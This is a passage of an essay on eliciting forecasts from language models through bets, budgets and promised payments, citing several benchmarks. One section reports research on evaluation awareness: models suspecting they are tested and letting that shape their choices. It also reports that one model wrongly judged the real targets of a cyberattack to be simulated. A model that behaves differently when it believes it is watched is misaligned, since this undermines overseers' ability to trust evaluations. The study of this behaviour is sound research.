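Some of the pattern in the table may reflect when the bets were made rather than confidence in particular predictions. The average balance grew from 1.0 million coins in the first round to 4.3 million before the last, so the average bet a model could afford rose from about 6,700 coins to about 29,000, and accuracy rose over the same period. The small bets were about as accurate as first-round bets overall (75%), and bets of 10,001 to 40,000 coins were about as accurate as last-round bets overall (87%), so timing alone could explain much of the difference in accuracy between the two sizes.

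It can't explain the 99%, and neither can a habit of placing the largest bets on the strong models, which were right 94% of the time on average. If a model had chosen 170 of those predictions at random, about ten would have been wrong, but only two of the largest bets were. The models therefore seem to have placed their largest bets on easier questions as well as on better models, although several runs may have bet on the same questions.

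Asking for a probability might have revealed as much as the bets did, but Todasco never asked for one, so his experiment compares bets only with yes-or-no answers. A probability is also easier to use, because anyone can calculate its Brier score, whereas a bet of 20,000 coins could show high confidence in the first round and low confidence in the last. In the first round of one run, Qwen bet one coin on each of the 150 predictions, so its bets didn't show which predictions it trusted more.

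One advantage of a budget is that a model that would say "95%" to every question still has to choose how to divide its coins. This could help with models whose stated confidence is a poor guide, such as the untrained Llama model in *Rewarding Doubt*, which tended to give only slightly higher ratings to its right answers. But asking a model to rank its predictions from most to least certain would force the same choice without mentioning money. A fair test would ask the same models for probabilities, rankings and bets on the same questions, and compare how well each separated right predictions from wrong ones.

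### The same forecasts with different bets

Models that nearly agree on the probabilities can still bet very differently. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models to forecast all 104 matches of the men's football World Cup. About a day before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 at bookmakers' odds. The prompt said the money was virtual.

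The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for the three possible results, so they run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the earlier scores. The calibration gap is for the result to which each model gave the highest probability. The last column gives the correlation between the size of a model's bets and its confidence in them.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration gap | Total bet | Return | Bet size and confidence |
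|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.116 | $1,519 | −18% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 0.111 | $1,471 | +8% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.068 | $8,660 | +4% | 0.54 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | 0.097 | $6,305 | +10% | 0.85 |
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.469 | – | – | – | – |

All four models picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, and none beat the bookmakers' odds. Gemini was the best calibrated on its top picks but had the worst Brier score. It also bet an average of $84 out of a maximum of $100, which left little room for larger bets on the forecasts it was most confident in.

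Ding and colleagues treat betting more when more confident as a sign of discipline. That would be right at even odds, as in Todasco's game, but bookmakers pay less for likely results. If a bettor gives a team an 80% chance of winning and a winning $1 bet returns $1.25, she only gets her dollar back on average. If she gives an underdog a 30% chance and a winning $1 bet returns $4, she gets back $1.20 on average, so she should bet more on the underdog even though she thinks it will probably lose.

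So Claude wasn't necessarily wrong to bet more when it was less confident, but it bet on advantages that didn't exist. It mentioned the odds in every forecast, yet 58% of its bets went against the bookmakers' favourite, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked. Grok's bets closely followed its confidence but hardly varied with the advantage it claimed to have over the odds (a correlation of 0.13). They returned about 10%, the same as betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have.

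Luck could easily have moved Grok's return by 15 points in either direction and Claude's by 27, according to a rough calculation that treats a model's bets as equal in size. The tournament also had slightly fewer upsets than the odds implied, which helped any model that backed favourites.

Every model could bet on every match, so the benchmark can't show whether betting improved the forecasts. The size of a bet is also not a consistent measure of confidence across models, because with the same instructions and $100 limit, one model bet more when it was confident and another bet less.

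### Whose money is at risk

If these models had traded real money, the account's owner would have borne the losses. A human trader who loses $500 has that much less to spend on things she wants, whereas a model that loses $500 would have a lower balance in its next prompt, if the owner chose to include it.

Real money could still improve a model's forecasts by changing what the owner does. An owner with $50,000 at risk has a reason to pay for better data and more computing time, to check the model's record, and to replace it if another model does better. If the owner retrains the model using the profits and losses as a reward, the mathematics of reward scale applies.

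A market would also give less weight to a losing model as its account shrank, as it does with people. This would happen even if the model didn't want anything. Play money would work just as well, as long as nobody refilled a losing account. The amount at risk mainly affects how carefully the people running the models choose and supervise them.

### Promises that a model may not believe

An empty promise creates no real stake, but it could still affect behaviour if the forecaster believes it, just as an employee might work hard for a bonus that the company secretly doesn't intend to pay. A genuine offer gives no incentive to someone who is sure it's a trick.

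In the simplest theory, a promise of k dollars that the forecaster thinks has a probability b of being kept is worth the same as a guaranteed payment of bk dollars. A trillion-dollar tip should then be a powerful incentive even to a sceptic, because a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion dollars is worth a million dollars. The tip failed in tests by Meincke and colleagues, which suggests that models don't respond to promises in this way. Disbelief is one possible reason, but the models may also have no use for money, or they may have had no better method available, in which case believing the offer would not have changed their scores.

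Recent models often question whether a situation is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated, and the test didn't involve paid forecasts. But a model that considers the possibility so often seems unlikely to believe a stranger's offer of a trillion dollars.

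Suspecting a test can also affect what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that evidence from inside the network linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show which way the awareness pushed the model, or how far. A forecaster that suspects a test might take more care because someone is grading it, or less because nobody will use the answer.

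In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic says it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that followed this advice would forecast just as carefully when it doubted a promise as when it believed it. It should also be just as careful with no promise at all, so adding one would make no difference.

Models can also mistake real situations for fake ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, often concluded on invalid grounds that the real people it was targeting in a cyberattack were simulated. So a model may not believe an offer even when it is genuine.

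An obviously invented stake could even make forecasts worse if the model treats the whole task as fiction. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models the same news articles but asked for the forecast either directly or as part of a script in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. OpenAI's o3 did worse with the script, with a Brier score of 0.199 compared with 0.135 when asked directly. The script prompt also stressed that the two forecasters are never wrong, which may have encouraged overconfidence, so the fictional setting may not explain the whole difference. Todasco's models were given the role of an expert gambler playing for invented coins, which is a step toward fiction, although they didn't forecast as characters in a story.

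A developer could create a real stake by promising to give money to a charity of the model's choice, with the amount set by a proper scoring rule, and then paying it. The hard part would be convincing the model that the developer will pay. A person can learn to trust an organiser who has paid her before, but a model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The developer would have to put the record of past payments in the prompt, where anyone could forge it, or in the training data, which would alter the model.

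To test whether a model responds to belief in a payment or only to the wording of the offer, the developer could run three versions of the same prompt: one with the documented offer, one that describes the same payment as imaginary, and one with no payment. If the first two produced equally accurate forecasts and both beat the third, the wording would explain the improvement. If the documented offer did better than the imaginary one, the developer could raise it from $1 to $1,000 to test whether its size mattered.
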